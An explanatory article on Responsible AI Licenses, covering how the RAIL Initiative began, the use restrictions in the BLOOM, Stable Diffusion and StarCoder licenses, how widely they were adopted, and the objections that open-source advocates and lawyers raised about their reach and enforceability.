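# Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) and use restrictions on AI models

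## From ethics guidelines to license clauses, 2018 to 2021

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) let a developer share an AI system while forbidding some uses of it. A RAIL might let anyone copy and modify a program but not use it to predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the program, or something built from it, must bind the next recipient to the same prohibitions. A volunteer group, the RAIL Initiative, formed around 2019 and wrote the first of these licenses for source code and finished software. Versions for AI models came in 2022, starting with the license for the language model BLOOM.

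### Licenses, weights and control

Copyright law reserves certain acts to the author of a work, including copying it and making new works from it. In a license, the rights holder lets other people do some of these things on stated terms. Permissive licenses common in software, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use in return for attribution. Other licenses restrict what users may do with the work. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) points out that vendors routinely limit a program to a customer's internal use or to particular countries. A licensee who breaks the terms can face legal claims for breach of contract and for infringement of the underlying right.

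An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers learned in training. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* distinguishes the model from its data and the source code that runs it, since each can carry its own license. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further for a new purpose and pass it on to others, usually without the developer knowing. The RAIL Initiative gives the example of a tool that speeds up cancer diagnosis and is also used in a surveillance system.

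A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and offers only remote access can cut off customers who misuse the model, but outside researchers cannot freely inspect it or build on it. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-3 in 2020. It had earlier published only a much smaller version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. Behavioral-use clauses, which are license terms that limit what the licensed work may be used for, were meant as a compromise that would let developers publish a model and keep a legal claim against certain uses of it.

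### What open source forbids, and two attempts to forbid harm

Programmers were already firmly opposed to such clauses. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves licenses, maintains the criteria a license must meet to count as open source. Criterion 5 is that the license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons." Criterion 6 bars it from restricting use of the program "in a specific field of endeavor," such as business or genetic research. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) justifies both criteria on the practical grounds that a project gains from the widest range of contributors and that commercial users should not feel shut out. A license may warn users about export-control law but may not make compliance with it a term. The organization openly accepts that these rules protect people with bad intentions, in a line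 that Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) quotes: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

Bruce Perens, who wrote these rules, had in mind a circuit-simulation package from the University of California whose license barred the South African police from using it, as he recalls in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*. By the time he came across the license, apartheid was over and the force had Black officers. The license still barred them from using the software, though they had never needed it.

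The best-known attempt to forbid harm through a software license is a sentence in Douglas Crockford's license for JSON software: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The license, which carries a 2002 copyright date in SPDX's *JSON License*, is otherwise the MIT license, and it defines neither "Good" nor "Evil." Fontana (2017), in *Seven Notable Legal Developments In Open Source In 2016*, could not tell whether Crockford meant the sentence as a joke, a political statement or both, and reports that Crockford boasted of giving IBM and its "minions" special permission to use one of the tools for evil. The Free Software Foundation classed the license as non-free, arguing that nobody could assume the restriction was unenforceable.

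Hardly anyone changed their behavior because of the sentence, since most users could persuade themselves that they were not doing evil, as the licensing lawyer Meeker (2019) observes in *Good and not Evil*. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which had long accepted the license, banned new uses of it in its projects after a contributor complained that it was "substantially hindering downstream adoption." The vague clause deterred cautious users, who had lawyers to satisfy, without restraining bad actors.

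Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License, first released in September 2019, was a more serious effort. It came slightly after the first RAILs but drew far more argument from open-source developers. Ehmke and others founded the Ethical Source Movement around the same concern, that programmers felt helpless when they learned who was using their code. Their standard example was Palantir, a data-analysis company that used open-source libraries in its work for US immigration enforcement.

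The original text barred uses that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of "underprivileged individuals or groups." Perens objected that people disagree about what harm is, and that even a war of liberation would violate the clause, because its losers end up underprivileged. By early October 2019, when Boing Boing (2019) reprinted the license, Ehmke had dropped "underprivileged" and tied the clause to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The next version prohibited any use that broke laws protecting human, civil, labor, privacy, environmental, economic "or similar rights." The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) called this "broad and subjective" and doubted that a company operating in many countries could ever be certain it complied.

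*Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses* (Travers, 2020) reproduces a March 2020 exchange in which Drew DeVault, who ran a code-hosting site, gave a concrete example of the difficulty. Under the license, the most protective of the applicable laws governed. DeVault asked whether his site would be in breach if some country outlawed Bitcoin's electricity consumption and a user uploaded Bitcoin's code. Ehmke conceded that the first version had been "deeply flawed" and promised clearer wording. Ehmke also argued that, regardless of what any court might decide, Palantir's lawyers would avoid software under such a license because being caught using it would be a public-relations disaster. If that is right, vague wording might even help, but it would deter harmless companies for the same reason.

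Version 3.0 followed in October 2021. According to Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021), the license's drafters took most of the standards from the Universal Declaration and two UN human-rights covenants, reworded government duties to bind companies, and moved more specific causes into optional modules. These standards improve on "harm," though their scope remains enormous. The Organization for Ethical Source, which published the license, acknowledges that it deliberately fails the Open Source Definition and that only litigation can settle whether it is enforceable.

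Precise restrictions could also fail. Meeker describes a license that barred 16 named organizations from using the software project Lerna because of their ties to immigration enforcement. One developer applied the license, and the project's maintainer soon withdrew it, judging its effect "almost 100% negative."

### The founding of the RAIL Initiative

The people behind RAILs came from AI research rather than open-source activism. VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* reports that they met in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University cochaired the academy. He worked on RAILs with Danish Contractor of IBM Research, Daniel McDuff of Microsoft Research, Julia Haines and Jenny Lee of Google, and Christopher Hines, a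 patent lawyer at K&L Gates.

Members of the RAIL Initiative have dated its beginnings to both 2018 and 2019. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (Mcduff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the proposal to 2018, and the initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* dates even the introduction of the first licenses to that year. But the initiative's own timeline puts the release of its first prototypes in January 2019, and the source-code license is dated February 12, 2019. According to VentureBeat's launch report, Hines wrote both original licenses after talking with the others for most of the preceding year, which probably explains the discrepancy. If so, the idea and much of the drafting date from 2018, while publication and the formal initiative date from 2019.

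The RAIL Initiative has stayed a volunteer organization. Contractor signs *Responsible AI licenses* as its chair, and a steering committee reviews proposals for new work. After developers began releasing large models under RAILs, the initiative's *Call for Participation* invited outsiders to join three working groups, on tooling and procedural governance, on licensing and legal questions, and on advocacy and public policy. Their proposed projects included a public library of use restrictions and a place to report misuse. Jesse Josua Benjamin and Scott Cambo later led the tooling group, for which Tim Korjakow built a license generator. By 2023, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of AI models, was writing as a member of the initiative (Muñoz Ferrandis 2023, *Responsible AI Licenses*). The initiative does not police how models are used. It advises a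 developer who discovers a violation to talk to the violator first, then to ask the hosting platform to take the model down, and to go to court only in exceptional cases.

### The first licenses and the 2020 symposium

The initiative began with two sample texts. An end-user license governed how customers could use a finished software package, and a source-code license governed what other developers could do with the code. The latter, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License* preserves in full, grants a free worldwide right to copy, modify and redistribute, on condition that every redistribution includes the complete license. Then comes a list of forbidden uses under four headings:

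| Heading | Examples of what the license forbids |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Inferring a person's name, gender, race, religion, location or health |
| Computer-generated media | Making realistic fake images, video or audio of people or events without a caption, watermark or metadata label |
| Health care | Setting insurance premiums or denying claims; diagnosing a condition without human oversight |
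| Criminal | Predicting that someone will commit a crime, or is a criminal, from their face or personal data |

This addresses vagueness differently, by having a licensee check a use against a list rather than judge whether it is evil or violates any human-rights law anywhere. The drawback is that a concrete description covers every use that fits it, even if the use is harmless. The surveillance clause prohibits inferring anyone's age or location, with a narrow exception for accessibility features, and on its face that covers a photo album that guesses where a picture was taken.

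After a forbidden use, the licensor could terminate the license, disable the software through built-in instructions and demand the return of every copy. The licensor could also post a notice on its website for a year, "indicating that this License was violated by the Licensor." The last word must be a slip for "Licensee", and it also appears in the sample license that Contractor and colleagues published three years later. Hines did not consider the texts finished law and told VentureBeat to expect "several legal challenges."

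The founders had not settled where the list should come from, and they did not think six people should decide. In January 2020, a working group on responsible AI licensing formed at the IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards. The founders also planned a symposium at Stanford that March, in a series run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI postponed the physical meeting because of COVID-19 (AAAI, 2020), and the group met online on November 11 and 12. The RAIL Initiative's *AAAI Spring Symposium 2020* (2020) lists talks on AI ethics, misinformation and data licensing, along with two brainstorming sessions, one on use cases and one on adoption. The organizers hoped to collect use cases from which they could write licenses for particular domains.

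### "Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI"

Contractor and colleagues set out the theory behind this approach in a preprint the same month, and presented a revised version at FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They start from a gap between ethics principles and legislation. Companies and institutes had published dozens of sets of AI ethics principles, but nobody could enforce them, which invited accusations of "ethics washing." Legislation is enforceable but slow, whereas a license is available now and its author can tailor it to a single system.

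They distinguish this from "Good, not Evil," which they consider probably unenforceable because no court could apply an objective definition of evil. A licensor should use clear language and verifiable criteria. They then show two ways to arrive at a clause, stressing that the results are illustrations, not recommendations.

One way to draft a clause is to start from a published principle. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of principles for responsible AI, holds that nobody should use AI to imitate or alter a person's appearance or voice in order to damage a reputation or manipulate others. In the corresponding clause, the licensee promises not to use the technology to mimic or change someone's likeness, voice or "other identifiable characteristics" with the aim of harming that person's reputation. This turns a general principle into a promise that the licensor can sue over.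 But the clause omits manipulation, so it would seem to allow a fraudster to clone a relative's voice to extract money, since that harms nobody's reputation. Another example clause is too broad. It forbids distributing "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda," terms that a court would find little easier to apply than "evil."

The other way starts from what a model cannot do. IBM researchers had proposed FactSheets, standardized documents in which developers record how they tested a system and where it fails. One published example describes a model that forecasts weather conditions such as temperature, visibility, humidity and wind speed. Its training data came from the northeastern United States, and the FactSheet reports that its predictions for anywhere else are very poor. Contractor and colleagues reason that a pilot, a ship's captain or an official planning an evacuation might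 rely on a worthless forecast. The resulting clause forbids the licensee to provide weather predictions "outside of the northeastern sector of the United States."

The method works well here because the restriction rests on a measured defect, and a map is enough to tell whether a forecast for Texas breaks it. But the restriction is broader than its reasoning justifies, since it bans harmless hobby forecasts as well as storm warnings. It can also remain in force after the defect is fixed. If the license extends its restrictions to modified versions, as RAILs do, the ban still applies even after a developer in Houston retrains the model on Texan data and the forecasts become good. The initiative later advised developers in such cases to ask the original licensor for a separate license, which works only as long as the licensor responds.

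A use restriction is easier to write than to enforce. Contractor and colleagues advise licensors to consider how they would detect a violation, what its consequences would be and how they could enforce the license. They note that an owner can find an unlicensed photo online much more easily than an unlicensed copy of a spelling corrector inside someone's product. Audits or periodic reports can help, if the license requires them. Violations range from an inadvertent breach that a polite notice will cure to the irreversible leak of secret code, and a license should provide for each. A company that runs its software as an online service can cut off a violator's access, but other licensors depend on the threat of a lawsuit. Developers who release model weights for download also depend on that threat, and they have the weakest means of detecting violations.

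The paper concedes much of this. It says that licenses are useful only if someone enforces them, and that unenforced ones could make ethics washing worse. It gives the example of an independent developer who shares a system on GitHub and finds a large corporation violating the terms. Its suggestions for that developer are modest: communities that publish lists of violations, and pro bono lawyers who take up the worst cases collectively. It says adoption may be the greatest challenge. It also calls for standard clauses, because users would face a confusing range of licenses if every developer wrote a custom list.

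The 2022 version acknowledges two more problems. First, some open-source licenses, including GPL version 3, forbid anyone to add restrictions when passing code on, so a developer cannot put use restrictions on code received under those terms. Apache 2.0 allows them. Second, a person who objects to the terms cannot refuse them and still use the software, and this kind of licensing may entrench the advantage of whoever already owns the technology.

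## The licenses for BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and StarCoder, 2022 to 2023

BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face with support from French public research bodies, wrote the first RAIL that let anyone use an AI model, even for profit. According to *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), more than 1,000 volunteers took part between May 2021 and July 2022. They trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that covers 46 languages. Contractor dates its release to July 12, 2022.

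### Why BLOOM did not get an open-source license

BigScience put BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0 and could have done the same with the weights. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, counsel at Hugging Face, told Analytics India Magazine that the participants decided against it because of what people might do with the model. He added that open-source licenses were designed for software rather than weights and cannot contain ethical restrictions on use. Only the inability to restrict use ruled them out, since a lawyer can adapt Apache's wording to cover weights, as much of the BLOOM license does.

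The RAIL Initiative and BigScience developed the alternative license together. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, the list of prohibited uses drew on BigScience's model card, which describes the model's intended uses and limitations, and on its ethical charter, which participants had negotiated by consensus. Pistilli and colleagues describe the license as the means of giving the charter's values legal force.

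### The terms, paragraph by paragraph

BigScience (2022) dated its RAIL License v1.0 May 19, about two months before BLOOM came out. Paragraph 2 gives everyone a free, worldwide, perpetual copyright license to copy, modify, sublicense and distribute the model. Paragraph 3 adds a license to any contributors' patents that the model would otherwise infringe. A user who sues, alleging that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent license. Both grants are "irrevocable" but subject to the license's other terms, and the license does not specify what happens to them when someone breaks a use restriction. The RAIL Initiative's 2019 source-code license had provided for termination and the return of every copy.

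The BLOOM license defines derivatives broadly, covering modified versions of BLOOM and any other model created by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, activations or outputs so that it performs similarly. The definition explicitly includes distillation, which means training another model to imitate BLOOM, and training on text that BLOOM has generated. A small model trained from scratch on sample dialogues written by BLOOM is therefore a derivative, even though it contains none of BLOOM's weights.

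Paragraph 4 of the BLOOM license requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own license or contract and to notify recipients of them. Distributors must also provide a copy of the BLOOM license, mark the files they changed and keep the copyright notices. Running the model as an online service counts as distribution. Distributors can otherwise set their own terms, charge money and keep their modified weights private. Contractor compares the requirement to pass on the restrictions to copyleft, the open-source rule that modified versions must stay under the original license, but here only the prohibitions have to carry over. Muñoz Ferrandis sees the result as decentralized control, because everyone who passes the model on becomes a licensor who may, but need not, enforce the restrictions.

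Paragraph 5 makes the list in Attachment A binding, limits use to lawful purposes and requires users to hold their own users to the same rules. Under paragraph 6, BigScience claims no rights in what the model generates, but users are accountable for it and may not use it in ways the license prohibits. So someone who generates a harmless-looking text and later gives it to patients as medical advice still breaches the license.

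In paragraph 7 the licensor reserves the right to restrict violators' use "remotely or otherwise," to update the model electronically and to alter its output through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The license for StarCoder, a code-writing model from the later BigCode project, has a similar clause. BigCode admits that the model has no built-in switch, so in practice the licensor can restrict use only where it hosts the model.

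### The thirteen prohibitions

Attachment A lists 13 forbidden uses, and what a licensor would have to prove differs widely among them.

| What makes the use a breach | Prohibited uses in the BLOOM license |
|---|---|
| A harmful purpose | Exploiting or harming minors; spreading verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others" |
| A harmful purpose together with actual or likely harm | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or mental condition, to distort someone's behavior |
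| Either intent or effect | Discriminating on legally protected grounds; discriminating against or harming people based on their social behavior or personality |
| The result or its potential, whatever the intent | Personal information that can be used to harm someone; fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation |
| The act itself | Breaking any applicable law; generating text without disclosing that a machine wrote it; defaming, disparaging or harassing others; impersonating others; giving medical advice and interpreting medical results; producing information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes |

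The prohibitions that depend on the user's purpose are narrow, and violations are hard to prove. A spammer who publishes false health tips for advertising money can say he never meant to harm anyone. The discrimination clauses are much stricter. An employer whose BLOOM-based screening tool rejects more women than men can breach them without knowing it.

The absolute prohibitions are the easiest to check, but they also forbid much harmless or useful work. Read literally, the asylum clause bars a refugee charity from using BLOOM to translate a client's statement for her application. The clause gives predicting crime as an example, which suggests that the drafters had state surveillance in mind, but it applies equally to the authorities and the people who appear before them. The word "disparage" could also cover a harsh restaurant review.

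In a Hugging Face discussion thread opened by yjernite, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher called murawaki said the disclosure duty threatened their whole field, linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages inside ordinary-looking text. The technique could one day help people evade censorship, and newer methods use a language model to write the cover text. A label saying that a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose, since the censor is not supposed to suspect anything. BigScience thanked murawaki and promised to discuss the point internally. The clause's wording supports the objection, because it applies "in any context" and has no exception for research, so it forbids even a laboratory demonstration if the text carries no disclaimer.

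### A worked example: explaining laboratory results

Suppose a firm fine-tunes BLOOM to explain patients' blood-test results in plain language and offers the tool on its website for a monthly fee. Neither the fine-tuning nor the fee in itself breaks the license. But the new model is a derivative and offering it through the website counts as distribution, so the use restrictions and the pass-on requirement apply.

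The firm breaches paragraph 5 the first time it delivers an explanation, because Attachment A forbids "medical results interpretation." This is true even if the explanations are correct, a doctor checks each one and the site urges patients to see their physician. The firm also breaches the disclosure clause if it does not disclose that a machine wrote the text, and the clause on unlawful use if the law requires approval for such a tool and the firm has none.

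The firm must still put all 13 restrictions into its terms of service, tell customers that they apply, supply the BLOOM license, mark modified files and keep the original notices. Those terms would forbid customers to use the product for the only thing it does. The firm does not have to publish its weights or training data.

The firm could ask the licensor for an exception, as the RAIL Initiative suggests in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post about the later general version. But BLOOM's license names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience" and does not specify who may act for them.

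### Open RAILs and Hugging Face's campaign

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether the model was open. The name "RAIL" did not make clear that they could redistribute it. Meta had also released its language model OPT-175B and its vision model SEER under licenses that restricted use but allowed only research. In August 2022 the RAIL Initiative responded with a naming scheme. Letters after the name show what the restrictions apply to: D for data, A for an application or online service, M for a model and S for source code. A license that restricted both a model and its source code would be a RAIL-MS.

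The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the work and its derivatives as they choose, as long as they keep the use restrictions. BLOOM's license is therefore an OpenRAIL-M, while Meta's research-only licenses are RAILs without the prefix. The prefix made the redistribution terms clear but invited confusion with open source, and BigCode later had to explain in its FAQ that its OpenRAIL did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

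BigScience also turned the BLOOM license into a general one, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, which applies to any model, including image generators. BigScience (2022) dated it August 18. The RAIL Initiative described the text as almost the same, with "information" widened to "information and/or content." In another important change, the general license forbids impersonation only "without their consent" and gives deepfakes as an example, whereas BLOOM's license forbids all impersonation. Under the general license, an actor can therefore agree to have a model imitate her voice.

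Hugging Face promoted the new licenses. Muñoz Ferrandis published an article about the OpenRAIL framework on Hugging Face on August 31, 2022. In a post titled *OpenRail license*, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked Meta to consider relicensing its science model Galactica. Hugging Face also included RAILs in the menu developers use to choose a license for their models. A lawyer writing for Sonar, a software company, expected the licenses to spread through this menu and thought that RAIL might become "the most important license of the next 3-5 years."

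### What the later licenses changed

The image generator Stable Diffusion brought BLOOM's license terms to a far larger audience. Its developers first shared the weights under a short notice that reserved all rights and forbade redistribution. Esser's code change, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced that notice with a license adapted from BLOOM's. The research group CompVis published the new license as *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), dated August 22, four days after BigScience's general license. Stability AI, the company that backed the model, used a revised version of the license for Stable Diffusion 2 in November. StarCoder's license, which followed in May 2023, was a more thorough rewrite.

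| Subject | BLOOM RAIL and BigScience OpenRAIL-M | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M and OpenRAIL++-M | BigCode OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prohibitions | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| Machine-generated content | Must carry a disclosure in any context | No rule | Must carry a disclosure in public contexts |
| Impersonation | Forbidden; the general version allows it with consent | No rule | Forbidden if meant to deceive |
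| Discrimination | Forbidden by intent or effect | Forbidden by intent or effect | Forbidden only if intended |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden as a substitute for professional advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration | No information for use in these processes | Same | No fully automated decisions |
| Duty to use the latest version | Yes | Only in CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No |

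CompVis gave no reason in its license for dropping the clauses on disclosure and impersonation. It probably dropped the disclosure clause because it would have required every illustrator to label every picture. Dropping the impersonation clause is harder to explain, because making convincing fake pictures of real people is one of the most obvious misuses of an image generator. Without that clause, a licensor who objects to a faked photograph of a politician must show that its maker meant to cause harm by spreading false content, or that the picture defames, disparages or harasses someone.

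Stability AI's *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated November 24, has the same 11 prohibitions but changes paragraph 7. The licensor keeps the right to restrict violators but gives up the right to update the model remotely, and users no longer have to run the latest version. This license, too, contains no explanation. Plausibly, the old duty would have pushed users of version 1 to switch to version 2 whether or not they liked its images. According to SK Telecom, Stable Diffusion XL also came under OpenRAIL++-M, while the 1.x models stayed under the August license. Stability AI chose different terms for later models.

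BigCode, a project organized by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, had clearer reasons for its changes. OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* (2023) dates the license to May 4, 2023. OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) explains that company lawyers might find it hard to interpret the BigScience restrictions and match them with restrictions already in their contracts, which could deter companies from using the model. A company that built StarCoder into a product might have had to amend those contracts just to insert Attachment A. BigCode's licensing task force tested draft clauses against real commercial contracts to find such problems.

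Under the resulting paragraph 5.1, a distributor can either copy the restrictions or substitute similar ones that "accomplish the same purpose." BigCode gives the example of a company that turns StarCoder into an online coding assistant. The company can keep its standard terms of service if they already rule out the same conduct. This makes adoption easier, but two users of the same model may have agreed to slightly different restrictions, and a court would have to decide whether those restrictions accomplish the same purpose.

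The license also requires distributors to keep the model card and, if they change the model, to document the changes to the same standard or better. BigCode expected the EU's forthcoming AI Act to require this documentation. An interim license, BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, had already added a ban on generating malware and removed the duty to use the latest version. The final text states that the copyright and patent grants are conditional on compliance with Attachment A, and it no longer describes them as irrevocable. This resolves much of the uncertainty in BLOOM's license about what a violator loses.

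BigCode's FAQ mentions only one change to Attachment A among its main modifications, the malware ban. But compared with BigScience's general license, the BigCode license rewords ten of the 13 inherited prohibitions and makes nearly all of those ten narrower. Several now require intent. The employer whose screening tool unintentionally rejects more women no longer violates the discrimination clause, but may still violate the clause on unlawful use. The refugee charity can now translate its client's statement. The firm that explains blood tests probably complies too, if it presents the explanations as preparation for a doctor's visit and not a replacement for one. The steganographer no longer has to disclose a hidden message in a private email, but still has to disclose one in a public post.

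These changes remove much of the overreach in the BLOOM list. They also make violations harder to prove, because a licensor must now show the user's intent but usually sees only the user's actions.

### Models derived from Stable Diffusion

Developers soon fine-tuned Stable Diffusion for many styles and subjects. Each of these versions is a derivative, as is a model trained on Stable Diffusion's pictures to imitate it, and all of them must carry the 11 prohibitions. Their makers can add stricter terms but may not remove the original restrictions. In *Update README.md*, the developer alfredplpl labeled a model "CreativeML Open RAIL++-M-NC," where "NC" stands for non-commercial.

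Many developers of derivatives appear to have ignored this rule. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared the license labels of parent models and their descendants in a dataset of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The label changed in about 15 percent of 320,065 cases. When developers changed it, they tended to move from restrictive licenses, including both Stable Diffusion licenses, to permissive or copyleft ones. Releasing a Stable Diffusion derivative under plain MIT terms violates the requirement to pass on the use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement, but the same pattern would appear if developers never read the parent's license.

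Studies of other models have found similar results. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) traced how licenses changed along chains of language models and found that about 35 percent of the patterns of change were incompatible. In roughly a fifth of the conflicts, a model whose license had AI-specific restrictions had a descendant whose license lacked them.

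*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traces models to the software that uses them and reports that only 0.4 percent of code repositories kept the obligations of their models' machine-learning licenses. That figure probably makes violations look more common than they are, because a programmer who puts an MIT license on her own code does not relicense the weights that the code downloads. If she bundles the weights with her code or offers the model as an online service, however, she must pass the full list of prohibitions on to her users.

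## Rapid adoption and the objections of open-source advocates and lawyers, 2023 to 2024

In September 2022, a month after the release of Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face hosted 209 model repositories under RAILs, about 1 percent of those with any license. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 a year later in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). By then RAILs covered 24 percent of 174,163 licensed repositories, second only to Apache 2.0 at 38 percent. Keller and Bonato had already found OpenRAILs to be the second most common licenses in February 2023, when they studied 39,000 repositories for the think tank Open Future in *The Growth of responsible AI licensing*.

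These counts probably overstate how many developers wanted use restrictions. Text-to-image models were the most common kind under RAILs, and many of them must have descended from Stable Diffusion, whose license required anyone who made a derivative to keep its use restrictions. RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. The 24 percent figure also excludes repositories with no license, which RedMonk (2026) later found make up almost 70 percent of the models on the site.

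McDuff's coauthors include several people who wrote or promoted RAILs, among them Contractor and Muñoz Ferrandis. To learn why developers adopted the licenses, the team interviewed four experienced AI researchers and software developers for half an hour each. All four had recently released a project under a license with use restrictions, so the interviews don't show why other developers declined. The four wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. One said that licensing was "not our expertise." Another decided against editing an existing open-source license because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

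The team also collected 77 clauses from seven licenses, including BigScience's OpenRAIL, Meta's license for its Llama 2 language model and a license for robotics software. Two team members sorted the clauses independently, and the team then reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost every license addressed discrimination, disinformation and unlawful use, but only some restricted military uses.

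McDuff and colleagues conclude that the licenses need "standardized customization." Their proposed license generator would put the same core prohibitions in every license and let developers add others for fields such as medicine. This would help companies that combine several models, since a product built from models under different RAILs will usually have to meet the strictest terms. With standard wording, a single court ruling could also clarify a clause for thousands of models. The team did not examine whether a court would enforce such a clause.

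### The open-source objection

RAILs fail the Open Source Definition because they restrict fields of use. The Open Source Initiative has applied that rule consistently. In July 2023 its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source, partly because of the restrictions in its license. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarizes a later webinar with McDuff, Contractor and Jenny Lee. Some people suggested calling models with use restrictions "responsible source" rather than open source. That would end the confusion over names, but people would still disagree about whether developers should restrict use.

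In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition, which applies the same principle to AI. Anyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, so a model under a RAIL cannot qualify. The definition requires developers to describe their training data in detail but does not always require them to release it. The Free Software Foundation, which also rejects use restrictions, considers that too lenient. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, reports that the foundation would not call a model free unless its training data was also free.

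The Free Software Foundation made its most direct statement on RAILs in April 2026, when its licensing and compliance manager called them nonfree and unethical. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation argues that denying people a program also stops them from using it for the common good. A good example is the refugee charity that BLOOM's license would bar from translating a client's asylum statement. The foundation also objects that RAILs do not require developers to release the source code, training data or training settings that users need to control their own computing. Permissive licenses do not require this either, so the objection is more an argument for copyleft than against use restrictions.

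Use restrictions also let developers judge other people's conduct. In January 2025, according to Slashdot's *FSF*, the foundation said that Meta's license for Llama 3.1 gave the company powers that only elected governments should exercise, through legislation. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley see some advantage in such private rules, because the First Amendment might prevent American lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a developer could forbid by contract. But they also worry about a few large companies controlling the flow of information, and they consider blanket bans on medical diagnosis with AI arguably harmful.

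A more practical objection is that RAILs conflict with the GPL's ban on added restrictions. McDuff and colleagues suggest a tool that would scan a project's components for such conflicts. It could warn the developer but not make the licenses compatible.

### Two replies from supporters

Alek Tarkowski, Open Future's director of strategy and another of McDuff's coauthors, answered the objection in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, published on the Open Source Initiative's own blog. He thinks it matters less whether RAILs meet the existing definitions than whether those definitions need to change. He gives the example of photographs shared under open licenses meant to encourage reuse. An unethical side effect was that they ended up in datasets for training facial recognition. The example shows that unrestricted sharing can do harm, but a use restriction would have prevented this harm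 only if the people compiling the datasets had obeyed it, and Tarkowski acknowledges that enforcement is unresolved.

On an October 2022 panel (transcribed as the Open Source Initiative's *How can the society as a whole maintain control of AI systems?*), Muñoz Ferrandis made a different argument. A company that spends millions adapting a model for one commercial service already restricts its use, because customers can buy only that service. A developer who publishes a general model cannot predict what it will produce or how people will use it. A license with use restrictions gives that developer some of the control that a closed product provides automatically.

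Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) later described OpenRAILs as a social institution that could set norms for sharing AI. People often follow norms that nobody enforces, so this defense does not depend on winning in court. But many developers of derivative models drop the restrictions, so they do not seem to have adopted the norm. Luis Villa, a lawyer on the 2022 panel, credited Muñoz Ferrandis with observing that model cards can matter as much as licenses. Unlike a license, which can only set limits, a model card can explain where a model performs badly and help people make better decisions.

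### Does anyone own the weights?

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a new model, a company called OtherCorp improves it, and someone uses OtherCorp's version to harass him online. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M forbids harassment, but the scenario raises the question of who could use the license to stop the harasser.

Whether a RAIL can be enforced against people who never agreed to it depends largely on whether copyright covers the model's weights. A contract binds only the people who entered into it, but anyone who copies a copyrighted work without permission infringes. An American appeals court relied on this in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), when it held that the terms of an open-source software license were enforceable conditions on the right to copy.

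Henderson and Lemley think model weights are probably not copyrightable in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office stated in 2023 that this person must have had "creative control" over the work. It compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Someone who trains a model is in much the same position, because they choose the data and the training method but an algorithm sets the billions of weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

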